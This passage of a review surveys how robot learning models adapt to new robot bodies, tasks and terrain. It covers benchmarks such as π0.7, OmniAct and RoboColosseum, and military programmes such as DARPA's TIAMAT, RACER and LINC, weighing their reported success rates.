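At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the demonstration. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict y − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. On the robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes five steps in the directions it predicts. Starting from noise helps because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the arm into the cup. Flow matching can produce either route, depending on the starting noise.

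The images and text used to train the vision-language model supply knowledge of words, objects and scenes. This helps π0.7 follow instructions unlike those in its robot data, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". Robot recordings link what the cameras show to the commands that move a particular arm. Domae and colleagues cite the roboticist Ken Goldberg's argument that robotics has no internet-scale source of such paired data.

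π0.7 also draws on web knowledge through a separate image generator. Given the current view and an instruction such as "open the fridge door", the generator draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later, and the policy works out the movement that leads there. In one test, Ai and colleagues had recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but none of the reverse. When they asked for the reverse, the robot needed the generated images to succeed.

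### RT-1, RT-2 and Open X-Embodiment

Google's RT-1, an early robot model built on the transformer, the type of network behind large language models, had 35 million weights. RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, had billions. Google made it by taking a model that already handled images and language and training it to output robot actions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so because the model had learned to recognize her from web data, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. But grabbing a can and moving it across a counter probably required no new kind of movement.

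Open X-Embodiment, also from 2023, addressed the shortage of robot data by combining datasets from many types of robot under common conventions. Its RT-X models showed that a policy could benefit from other robots' recordings, but later results were less consistent. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, note that training with such data often works little better than training on the target robot's data alone. They attribute this to large differences between robots in camera images and command formats, which existing datasets are too sparse to bridge.

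They address this by having the model predict something that looks similar on every robot, such as the path the gripper will trace across the camera image. Two arms may need different joint angles to carry a mug to a sink, but their grippers follow similar paths. They trained policies on simulated demonstrations from three arms, then gave each of three target robots 50 human demonstrations per task. On three of the four tasks, adding these predictions improved success by 5% when the policy had no earlier robot data, by 15% with 900 demonstrations per task from the other arms, and by 19% with 3,000. The predictions seem to help the policy both learn in general and use data from other robots.

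Transfer was weaker when the target robot had an unfamiliar gripper. Data from other arms then helped much less than data from the same robot, whereas with a familiar gripper they often helped as much or more. All the simulated robots also shared one command format and one controller, which removes a difficulty that real robots have. The success rates are slightly inflated because Sridhar and colleagues reported the best of three saved versions of each policy. On physical robots, the predictions improved task progress by 28% for policies pretrained in simulation.

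### Recent results on new tasks and robots

Physical Intelligence's models show how much the training data matter. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on failed and clumsy attempts, which would normally teach a policy bad habits. They labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and included these labels in the prompt during training. When they run the model, they prompt it for top quality and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, policies trained with the labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality data, while policies trained without them could get worse.

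The variety of the data mattered as well as the quantity. A model trained without the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks did much worse on new short tasks than a model trained without a random 20%. Both models had the same amount of data, so this supports the basic idea of the recipe, at least for short tasks.

Physical Intelligence's best-known transfer result involves folding shirts. The company had collected folding data mostly on small, light two-armed robots and none on its pair of UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier. Its model π0.7 still folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. The small robots' operators had often tilted the gripper against the cloth, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suits the larger arms.

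For comparison, ten experienced operators tried the same job on the UR5e by remote control for the first time. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and completed 90.9% of the steps on average, compared with 85.6% for the model. Matching their success rate is impressive, but they were beginners on these arms, so the result doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a practised operator. The model had already learned other tasks from recordings on the UR5e pair, so only the combination of robot and task was new. The main text doesn't give the number of robot attempts, which makes the model's 80% success rate hard to assess.

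Across their tests, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. They admit that such a large dataset makes it hard to say which tasks are really unfamiliar. Recordings of other activities may contain most of the movements a "new" task needs.

The robot still failed at longer new tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, when given only a single instruction. But a person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used records of this coaching to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. The coaching added no new movement data. A search team might prepare a robot in the same way if the robot could already make every movement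 the search required, but instructions alone probably couldn't teach it new movements, such as those needed to cross a bog.

In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took on the harder problem of controlling an arm the model has never controlled before. They generated about a million simulated arms with different lengths, joints, weights and motors, and trained one policy on successful runs from roughly 800,000 of them. Along with the camera images, the policy receives a description of the arm that gives each joint's position, axis of movement and connections to other joints, all measured from the camera's point of view. This lets the policy relate the arm's reach to the objects in front of it.

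In simulation, OmniAct succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 episodes with unfamiliar arms in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 17.8% for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. But another policy trained on the same simulated runs, without OmniAct's description of the arm, reached 57.9%, so most of the advantage over π0.5 probably came from the variety of arms in training. Cutting the number of training arms to an eighth reduced OmniAct's success rate by 26.8 percentage points.

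Fan and colleagues tested OmniAct on two physical robot arms that it had not trained on. They tested one task, picking up an object and placing it, from 20 starting positions per arm.

| Policy | Franka arm | OpenYAM arm with a new gripper |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, in a version trained for each arm | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Same simulated data as OmniAct, no description of the arm | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

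The description seems to matter most on the OpenYAM, which is lighter and shorter than almost all the simulated arms. The lead over MolmoAct2 is less certain. MolmoAct2 had trained on the OpenYAM but not with the new gripper, and a difference between 13 and 7 out of 20 attempts each could be chance.

Google's latest models are harder to judge. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* appeared in 2025. Its successor followed in July 2026, when *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as a model for whole-body control and fine hand movements. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reports Google's claim that the model can adapt to an entirely new robot body in a few hours. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives Google's test results. With a two-armed Franka and simple grippers, the model succeeded in 74.2% of general pick-and-place tests and 89.6% of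 precise insertions. Apptronik's Apollo humanoid picked objects off a shelf in 76.3% of tests and off the floor in 45.7%. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of tests but managed to screw one in only 36% of the time.

Innovation Post doesn't give the number of trials or say which tasks and robots were new to the model, so the percentages can't confirm the claim about a few hours. Google's own staff were fairly cautious. According to XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*, Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, wrote that moving skills from one robot body to another remains extremely difficult. Her colleague Kanishka Rao added that robots still learn much less efficiently than people, who can adjust after a single mistake. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a newer version as more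 dexterous, reliable and safe.

The Gemini Robotics 2 family includes a smaller model that runs on the robot without a network connection, which may matter more for field use. A robot searching a remote forest couldn't depend on a model in a data centre.

### Independent tests in unfamiliar places

Developers usually choose their own test tasks and set up the robot themselves. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, run by a team led from the National University of Singapore with up to 30 full-time robot operators. The team tested eight AI systems in September and October 2026 in places such as homes, offices, food courts, parks and factories.

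In the first part of the study, an operator invented a task with whatever objects were at hand, and two systems attempted it one after the other on the same robot. The operator didn't know which system was which. The systems had no training for the task or the place, although the vision-language-action models had learned from data on the same type of robot.

After 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, no system had succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories, such as stacking objects or handling cloth. The rates were low partly because some tasks were very hard. The systems succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at tasks that people rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for difficulty. But even on tasks rated 1 to 4, they succeeded in only 30.7% of attempts.

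These rates are far below the 60% to 80% that Ai and colleagues report for unfamiliar tasks. The results don't directly conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues tested π0.5, not the newer π0.7, and used different tasks. Still, a buyer should probably expect a robot's first attempts in an unfamiliar place to be closer to the operators' results than the developers'.

Three of the eight systems were general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which controlled the robots through a software interface. In 901 direct comparisons with specialised vision-language-action models, the general-purpose models got further with the task in 394, the specialised models got further in 265, and the rest were ties. Grok did worse than its specialised opponents, while the other two did better. Training on robot data therefore gave the specialised models no overall advantage on unfamiliar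 tasks.

Fine-tuning changed the picture. For each of 20 tasks, the team collected 100 demonstrations by remote control, fully fine-tuned five models on them and gave each model 25 trials. This makes 125 trials for each model on each robot:

| Success after fine-tuning | SO-101, low-cost arm | Franka, research arm | YAM, two arms | G1, walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
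| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

π0.5's results on the three arm systems are the best independent evidence here that the recipe can work quickly. If each demonstration took two minutes including the reset, 100 would take about three and a half hours, plus the time for training. However, the team collected the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the target data closely matched the test. The task matters too. In the flower-and-vase experiment described earlier, a policy that also started from π0.5 succeeded only 10% of the time after 4.3 hours of demonstrations.

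The humanoid failed all 625 trials, although the best model completed 23.2% of the steps on average. The humanoid's tasks included carrying a box and loading a washing machine, which can require balancing and handling objects at the same time. The tasks differed between robots, so the body alone may not explain the failures, but 100 demonstrations weren't enough.

A model's ranking on one robot was a poor predictor of its ranking on another. The researchers measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and found 0.24. Results without fine-tuning were an equally poor predictor of results after it. On the Franka, π0.5 came last of the five specialised models in the first part of the study and first after fine-tuning. The cause is unclear because the study compared only five models and used different tasks in each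 part. A team choosing a model for a new mission would do better to test models on its own robot and task than to rely on a general leaderboard.

Several of RoboColosseum's authors, including corresponding author Jiafei Duan, also worked on MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score of the specialised models in all six categories of the first part. Blind comparison reduces the risk of bias from this overlap, but two of the robots used training data from the MolmoAct2 project. The strong results for π0.5 after fine-tuning don't raise this concern.

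### What a new body still requires

A pretrained model can't control a new robot until its outputs fit the robot's controls. The SO-101 in RoboColosseum takes six numbers per command, the Franka eight and the two-armed YAM fourteen. Engineers can give the model a separate output layer for each robot, or reserve a fixed number of output slots and ignore those a robot doesn't need. OmniAct has 12 slots and fills them according to the arm's joints. Alternatively, the model can output the desired movement of the gripper, and separate software computes the joint angles that produce it.

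Even robots that take commands in the same format may move differently. Suppose a model outputs "one centimetre forward" at every step. A robot that runs at 50 steps a second would move at 50 centimetres a second, while one that runs at 20 steps a second, as Physical Intelligence's UR5e arms do, would move at 20 centimetres a second. The slower movement might fail to push a drawer shut.

Calibration makes the robot's measurements match its surroundings. Engineers must determine where each camera sits relative to the arm, which way each joint counts as positive, and how far the gripper opens for a given command. If the software has a camera's angle wrong by two degrees, it misplaces an object one metre away by about 3.5 centimetres, enough for a narrow gripper to miss it. OmniAct's zero-shot transfer needs no demonstrations from a new arm, but it needs an accurate description of the arm and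 its camera positions, which can take a day to measure.

Contact is harder to correct in advance. Many controllers act like a spring that pulls the arm towards its commanded position with a force of roughly F = kΔx, where k is the stiffness and Δx is the distance still to go. If the commanded position is one centimetre below a tabletop, an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses with 2 newtons, and an arm with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre presses with 20 newtons. The same command might wipe the table with the first arm and crush a paper cup with the second. Such differences are common. Fan and colleagues give stiffness values for their two physical arms, and the Franka's joints are more than 100 times as stiff as the OpenYAM's.

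Recovery means stopping safely after something goes wrong, getting back to a workable position and trying again. It also depends on the robot's body. A robot that has learned to stand up after a fall can't pass that movement on to one with shorter legs and a heavier back. In RoboColosseum, people handled the stopping, ending LingBot-VLA's test with the YAM drawer after one trial and GR00T's test with the microwave after nine for safety reasons. They counted the remaining trials as failures.

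Domae and colleagues use the term "embodiment gap" for the difference between what robots can share and what a particular robot can carry out. To see where this gap remains, they mapped 21 systems or groups of methods, mostly for robot arms, on two axes. The horizontal axis shows what the robots share, from the most abstract to the closest to movement: goals and plans, visual cues about where to act, the desired motion of an object, actions and skills, and information about the body. The vertical axis shows the main work left on the target robot: connecting plans to its existing skills, calibrating it and matching its controls, managing contact and force, or ensuring safety and recovery.

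SayCan, a language-model planner, shares plans and depends on skills the robot already has. OpenVLA shares actions, and engineers still have to match its outputs to the target robot's controller. UMI and ALOHA, two systems for recording human demonstrations, also share actions, but their main remaining problem is reproducing the recorded motion with stable contact.

Three researchers independently placed the 21 groups. All three agreed on what the robots share (the horizontal position) for 16 groups, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They all agreed on the remaining work (the vertical position) for only 10 groups, with a kappa of 0.33. Most disagreements were about the boundary between calibration and contact, and the researchers added a rule for such cases before settling the final positions. The horizontal positions are therefore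 fairly dependable, but the vertical ones involve a good deal of judgement.

None of the groups is in the row for safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues conclude that safe stopping and recovery are not yet a central research target in the work they surveyed, and they caution that the empty row doesn't mean researchers have solved the problem. The method probably also contributes to the empty row. Each group has only one main position, so a system that needs both calibration and a way to recover from falls may appear only under calibration.

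A separate check that doesn't rely on the map supports their concern. Domae and colleagues looked at what had been published about work on the target robot for nine groups of systems. For seven groups, they couldn't find how often people had intervened, how often the robot had made unsafe contact or how it had recovered. A reported success rate may therefore reflect help from a person standing beside the robot, which a search robot out of its operators' reach wouldn't have.

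## How military programmes try to adapt systems to new missions

Armed forces often have to prepare a robot at short notice. A factory usually knows months ahead what its robot arms will handle next, but a military unit may learn in the evening that its search robot has to work in a forest the next morning, far from the engineers who trained it. Several military research programmes are trying to cut preparation time from weeks or months to about a day.

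### What changes with a mission

DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), a call for research proposals, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where almost everything it observes looks different. The ground may also change from concrete to mud, which affects how a robot moves. The task may change from mapping a building to finding injured people, or the unit may receive a different vehicle. These are all changes to the triple of robot, environment and task described earlier.

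Changes in the rules a robot must follow fit less well into the transfer learning framework. Suppose a search robot could enter any house on a training ground but needs permission to enter occupied houses in a real town. Its body, surroundings and goal might be almost identical, yet some actions that earned a reward in training are now forbidden. Engineers may have to retrain the policy if they built the old rule into the reward, but if a separate planner checks each action against a written list, they can edit the list instead.

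Adapting to an opponent who reacts is harder still. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army Journal article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. The system had no training examples of people moving like that. Unlike mud, an opponent can watch what the robot does and then behave in the way the robot handles worst. The distribution of inputs then depends partly on the robot's own policy π, so p(x) becomes p(x | π). Retraining changes π, and the opponent may then change its behaviour again.

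### Why armed forces want this within a day

In *From Abstraction to Reality*, Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) set out DARPA's case for adapting systems quickly. They argue that training in a highly realistic simulator takes far too long to fit into a 24-hour Air Force planning window. According to DARPA, such training can take months or even years for military platforms. For the 24-hour window, they cite a 2005 study of how a US air operations centre produces its air tasking order, the schedule that assigns flights.

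All the planning has to fit within the window, so only part of that time is available for retraining. If a team had 24 hours and needed six to collect data in the new place and eight to test the result and load it onto the robots, it would have ten hours left for training, so a method that takes 24 hours to train would be too slow.

West and colleagues set similar targets for land forces. They want software updates within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation where possible, and 24 to 72 hours for the full cycle of producing, checking and delivering an update. These targets are based on the pace of military operations and don't show that anyone can retrain a robot reliably in that time.

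### The hypothesis behind TIAMAT

DARPA's main programme on this problem is Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT). Its manager, Alvaro Velasquez, argued in DARPA's call that a policy trained in one detailed simulation fits that simulation too closely. Crude simulations produce data much faster and in greater variety, so he expects policies trained in them to learn general lessons instead of memorising details.

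In their full hypothesis, Noorani and colleagues propose combining many varied low-fidelity simulations with a limited number of high-fidelity ones, all linked by shared meaning. Domain randomisation usually varies the numerical settings within one simulator, whereas TIAMAT varies the simulators themselves. One simulator might be a flat grid in which the robot moves one square at a time, and another a furnished house with realistic images.

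The shared meaning comes from "semantic anchors", abstractions that stay the same across environments. For example, doors differ in shape and colour, but they all lead somewhere. An anchor can be a logical formula, a sentence or a traffic law. Users may define it, or software may infer it from the robot's observations.

A search mission could use a simple anchor of this kind:

searching → person seen → approaching → person reached → reporting → searching

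The robot could learn in a grid world to approach a person, report, and then resume the search. The same sequence applies in a forest, where only the parts that detect a person and move the legs need to change. The sequence is tiny compared with a network of several billion weights, so there is much less to relearn.

But the sequence helps only if the robot can detect when each event has happened. If its detector misses a person lying under leaves, the robot stays in the "searching" stage, however well it learned the rest. An anchor therefore shifts much of the difficulty to perception.

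The research institute SRI is one of the TIAMAT teams. Its *Teaching machines to learn like humans could help autonomous systems deal with unfamiliar environments* describes an approach that recognises objects by what they are for. A chair is something to sit on, so a stack of rocks may count as one. In a bombed building, a robot might treat a hole in a wall as a door. It would still have to consider its own body, because a hole that a person can climb through may be too high for a robot with short legs. SRI describes its aims but gives no test results.

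Some earlier research supports part of the hypothesis. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) describes a navigation study in which policies transferred better after researchers replaced the simulator's model of forces with a less realistic kinematic one, in which the robot simply moves as commanded. The benefit was greatest when training time was short, which is the situation that matters for TIAMAT. However, the study tested only one change to how a simulated robot moved, not many different simulators linked by anchors.

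Other results support more realistic simulation. The racing drone Swift and the ANYmal walking policy both relied on simulators that engineers had fitted to the real hardware. The best level of realism probably depends on what the robot is learning. A crude simulator may be enough for learning which room to search next, but not for learning how hard to push off from wet ground.

### Perception, planning and control

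Noorani and colleagues divide transfer into three types that fit this distinction. Perception transfer is the ability to interpret real sensor data, such as an image of a faded road sign. Planning transfer is the ability to choose actions when the world is less predictable than the simulation, for example when an unknown barrier blocks a route. Control transfer is the ability to carry out commands under real physical conditions, for example when running through mud.

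A robot needs all three parts to work at once. If each worked on 90% of missions and failed independently, the robot would succeed on only about 73%. The failures aren't independent, because one part uses another's output. If perception labels tall grass as a wall, even a perfect planner will send the search robot on a longer route around it.

The teams' proposals address different parts of the problem. The University of Michigan's team plans to keep one large general model and train a small one to correct for the differences between source and target. Johns Hopkins University's team combines low-rank adapters with scene graphs, which record objects and the relations between them. GE Research wants to build a series of intermediate simulators between a crude one and a realistic one, so that a policy can adapt in small steps. Oregon State University's team splits the work into two stages,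 one before the target is known and one afterwards, under a time limit.

TIAMAT also feeds experience back into the simulators to improve them. If the search robot keeps slipping on moss, engineers or software could add slippery patches to the crude simulations before the next round of training. Noorani and colleagues call this abstraction refinement.

### The two phases and their challenges

According to its official page, DARPA's Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies programme has two 18-month phases. Teams transfer policies from one simulation to another in phase 1, and from simulation to the real world in phase 2. Each phase has its own competition.

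Noorani and colleagues describe a challenge for four-legged robots that spans both phases. For phase 1, teams received several basic simulators and some example scenarios. At the evaluation, DARPA planned to give them new indoor and outdoor simulated environments and a sample instruction, and their systems would have one hour to explore and adapt. Each system would then receive a different instruction for each environment, and evaluators would score those runs.

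In one of the challenge's instructions, rain is forecast and the robot must find an umbrella, a suitable jacket and shoes. The robot has to work out that it needs a rain jacket, then search for all three items within a time limit.

In phase 2, teams will use a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, at an undisclosed location. They will have eight hours to practise on the terrain and adjust their systems. A matching simulation will let evaluators measure how much performance changes between the simulator and the physical robot. In both phases, the organisers want one flexible system rather than a set of ready-made solutions to switch between.

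These rules test fast adaptation, but under favourable conditions. A unit sent to search a collapsed building usually can't practise inside it for eight hours beforehand. The phase 1 systems also explore the environment they are scored in, so mainly the instruction is new in the final run.

A separate challenge, part of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, tests planning and control in driverless racing cars. The system might have to adapt to a change in the friction between tyre and track. At racing speed it has very little time to correct a mistake, so the challenge usefully complements a slow search for household objects.

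In 2025, Noorani and colleagues listed seven likely metrics for phase 1, and said that the evaluators would develop more detailed ones as the phase progressed:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | How close in meaning the object found is to the object requested |
| Semantic accuracy | How many objects on the expected list the robot found |
| Semantic localisation | Whether the robot named the right kind of place, such as the dining room |
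| Localisation accuracy | How far the reported position is from the object's true position |
| Adaptation time | How long the team spent fine-tuning the system for the challenge |
| Runtime | How long one complete run took |
| Inference time | How long the system took to compute one action |

Semantic similarity might use the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers that represent the objects' meanings:

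similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v could come from CLIP, a model that represents images and words in a common form. A value near 1 means that the two meanings are close, so a robot that returns a mug when asked for a wineglass may earn partial credit. This seems reasonable for crockery but less so for rescue work, where the model may represent an injured person and a sleeping one similarly.

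The list doesn't include falls, collisions or human interventions, although the final metrics may. The programme's main goal is to keep performance high as the transfer gap widens. To test this, evaluators need to measure the gap, but Noorani and colleagues admit that attempts to do so are still mostly notional.

### What TIAMAT has shown so far

DARPA doesn't appear to have published official phase 1 scores or named the teams that continued to phase 2. In March 2025, Noorani and colleagues described phase 1 as already under way, so on the original timetable it should have ended by September 2026. In its call, DARPA planned to use the first competition to cut six teams to three, but by 2025 the programme had 14 teams.

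The closest thing to a public result comes from the University at Buffalo's team, whose paper *VL-Nav* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 83.4% indoors and 75% outdoors on the challenge's navigation tasks. On physical robots, their system succeeded in 86.3% of experiments, including one run of 483 metres.

VL-Nav uses a vision-language model to split an instruction into smaller steps, such as exploring a floor or going to a particular jacket. As the robot moves, it builds a map of rooms and objects and saves the best picture of each object. To choose where to explore next, it scores places on the border between mapped and unmapped space:

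score = w₁ / (1 + d) + w₂ · V · U

d is the distance to the place, V measures how strongly the camera image suggests that the target lies in that direction, and U rises with the amount of unexplored space nearby. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between saving distance and following clues. Suppose both weights are 1. A corridor 4 metres away with V = 0.2 and U = 0.5 scores 0.30. A doorway 9 metres away with V = 0.9 and U = 0.8 scores 0.82, so the robot heads for the doorway. If it sees something that could be the target, it goes to check that first.

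The map of rooms and objects is much like a semantic anchor, because "a jacket in a bedroom" means the same thing in any building. But the system gets its knowledge of objects from existing models trained on large collections of images and text, so its success is probably stronger evidence for the value of those models than for training in many crude simulators. The team also reported its own scores. Because the simulated and physical tests used different tasks, the higher physical success rate doesn't mean that the system worked better outside the simulator.

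### Reusing driving software across vehicles and terrain

RACER, another DARPA programme, worked on fast off-road driving from 2021 and was ending in January 2026. Its researchers developed algorithms, datasets and neural networks for any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. The vehicles drive without GPS or a mapped route. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the software on two very different machines, a light buggy based on a Polaris vehicle and a heavy platform on a Textron M5 chassis.

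The software predicts what lies beyond the area its sensors can see, much as a driver expects a road to continue over a hill. When a prediction is uncertain, the vehicle should drive more cautiously. To prepare for a new place, engineers retrain the models that make these predictions. Stuart Young, the programme manager, said retraining used to take weeks and now takes a day.

This is the clearest public claim that a military programme has reached the one-day target. Outside the laboratory, an engineer brigade took the heavy platform to a mine-clearing demonstration in Texas in October 2025, and a cavalry unit sent the buggies on long reconnaissance drives during an exercise in California in November. One sergeant said the system worked very well for his unit's needs.

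However, DARPA gives no success rates, distances between interventions or comparison with a vehicle that hadn't been retrained. It also doesn't say whether the day includes collecting data and testing the new model. The exercises show that soldiers could use the vehicles, but not how much the retraining helped.

A change of vehicle raises a further problem, because a route that suits one robot may be impossible for another. To address this, Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the US Army's research laboratory, train one route planner on real-world data from many sources. For each type of robot, they then train a small model in simulation that predicts what that robot can and can't do. The planner might produce a route up some steps, which the small model would rule out for a wheeled robot but allow for a legged one. A unit with a new robot could then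 keep the planner and replace only the small model.

### Relearning control during operation

SpaceWar's *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021) describes DARPA's plans for Learning Introspective Control (LINC), which deals with changes that happen while a machine is in use. Military vehicles often stay in service for decades, and crews add equipment that the designers never expected. Extra weight or damage can make previously safe manoeuvres unsafe.

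LINC aimed to develop software that handles this in three steps. First, it would detect from the machine's own sensors alone that the machine was responding differently to commands. Then it would find new control laws, the formulas that turn a desired movement into motor commands. Finally, it would calculate what the machine could still do safely and explain this to the operator. For example, if one of the search robot's leg motors lost half its strength, the software might find a slower gait and warn the operator to avoid steep slopes.

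This goes further than rapid motor adaptation, which only selects from behaviour the robot has already learned. New control laws could cope with a wider range of damage, but nobody would have tested them before the machine used them. The 2021 announcement describes only the programme's goals, so we can't tell from it how well LINC handled this risk.

### Changing software between flights

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for flight tests, is an example of rapid change between uses. DARPA reported in 2024 that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots were on board to take control if necessary.

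That is a fast pace for aircraft software, where a fault can be fatal. But the number of changed lines is a poor measure of how much the learned policies changed. The teams were also improving one aircraft within one test programme, with engineers and a test range at hand. A front-line unit preparing for an unfamiliar mission would have far less support.

### Smaller studies of adaptation

Ganger, Bloch and Haggerty (2024), in *Transfer learning for adaptable autonomy*, tested transfer learning on neural networks that autonomous vehicles use to track moving objects and predict their behaviour. Starting from a baseline scenario, they changed the mission, the adversary, the environment or the tracked object's behaviour. Their abstract reports positive transfer with less training data in all four cases, even when the number of inputs or outputs changed. It doesn't give the amount of data saved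 or the final accuracy, so the result supports the idea of using transfer learning to adapt systems to new missions but doesn't show whether a unit could retrain such a network in a day.

In September 2026, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues published a more ambitious proposal, *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, which would let the robot learn by itself after deployment. The lead author works at Skylark Labs, which is developing the system, and some of the co-authors are at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. They tested the proposal on an arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a drone and an off-road vehicle.

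The large networks in a CFAM stay fixed after training. New skills go into a separate memory, where each entry holds a movement and the positions of the key points around it. To reuse a movement, the software looks for the transformation T that best moves the stored points A onto the points A′ in the current scene:

T* = argmin over T of [ D(TA, A′) + λΩ(T) ]

D measures the remaining mismatch, Ω penalises complicated transformations, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If a cup is now 20 cm further left and turned 30 degrees, the software shifts and turns the whole stored arm movement by the same amount. For a legged robot, the key points could be obstacles and waypoints on the ground.

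If the situation was slightly unfamiliar and the sensors show that the movement succeeded, the robot stores the adjusted movement as a new entry. This takes one example and no further training of the networks. A robot that learned a route through grass could gradually extend its skill to dense weeds.

In tests on a series of varied cases, this process raised the success rate of the robot's actions from 74.0% to 87.9%. Singh and colleagues also measured forgetting in simulation. After the system learned a series of new tasks, its performance on the earlier ones fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 points for low-rank adapters. An engineer could reduce the adapters' forgetting by training a separate one for each site, but the robot would then have to select the right one.

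These results are promising but narrow in scope. The system can only extend skills it already has, and Singh and colleagues exclude entirely new kinds of task and learning from failures in the field. The robot checks its own success, and they don't report how often this check is wrong. If the check accepted a bad foothold as a good one, the robot could store the mistake and repeat it. The tests on physical robots used the company's own data, and the main comparisons come from the developers.

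### Adapting between engagements

West and colleagues argue that armies should focus on adapting robots between engagements, because they consider adaptation during contact with an enemy unrealistic with current technology. Between missions, specialists can collect the robot's recordings, find out what went wrong, retrain a model and check it before anyone depends on it.

They distinguish adaptability from three related qualities. A flexible system can choose among roles its designers prepared, a robust one keeps working despite disturbances, and a resilient one recovers after damage. An adaptable system changes in response to something new. By these definitions, domain randomisation mainly makes a robot robust, a library of ready-made adapters makes it flexible, and retraining it after it first performs poorly in the forest makes it adaptable.

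West and colleagues describe cases in which units made such changes quickly. After Russian forces changed their camouflage in 2022, Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers retrained the image-recognition model used by reconnaissance drones and issued an update within days. When jamming cut the radio links to a group of robotic vehicles during a NATO exercise, technicians fitted different communication equipment overnight. This fix involved no learning, and it shows that new hardware may solve a problem faster than new training.

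If each unit finds its own programmers to improvise changes, robots of the same type may end up with different software whose quality nobody has checked. West and colleagues propose a dedicated support team with technicians and AI specialists, a local simulation for testing updates, and pre-approved limits on what the team may change. They find that the Australian forces lack such teams, the specialists to staff them and a quick way to approve software changes. Many robots also don't store their data in a form that a unit could use for retraining.

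The case for adapting systems between engagements is convincing where a mistake could injure someone, because it leaves time for testing. Some adjustments are still needed during a mission. A search robot weighed down by mud, for example, can't wait until the next day to change its gait. It is probably safest to let the robot make small adjustments within behaviour that engineers have already tested, and to change the model itself only after the robot returns.

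West and colleagues are less convincing about the benefit of retraining against an opponent. They say the Marines who fooled the surveillance system wouldn't have had the same success on later days if the developers had retrained it with the new recordings. That may be true of somersaults and cardboard boxes, but the Marines could have tried other tactics. The exercise didn't test a retrained system.

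### Who has measured a real change of mission

Most of the favourable figures so far come from the people who built or managed the systems. However, DARPA has run demanding tests of search robots in its Triage Challenge, a three-year competition to find and assess injured people. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage Challenge* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that a University of Maryland team won the autonomous systems contest in November 2026 with drones and four-legged robots. The scenarios included a military compound, a residential area after a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure.

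According to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, medics working with the winning team's robots found all the casualties, while medics without robots found about half. People controlled the robots manually for almost 40% of each run. The result is good evidence that robots can help medics in several settings, but not that they could work alone. It also doesn't measure transfer, because the team had years to prepare for this kind of mission and nobody compared the robots before and after retraining for a new one.

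At a US Army competition for humanoid robots, a robot from IHMC Robotics followed voice commands across a field, but a person steered it by remote control through woods and over gravel, according to Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026). The robot later collapsed, and people had to carry it away on a stretcher. Robert Griffin of IHMC said that each of the Army's requirements was beyond current technology. The Army was surveying what the technology could do, so the event can't show whether retraining would have helped.

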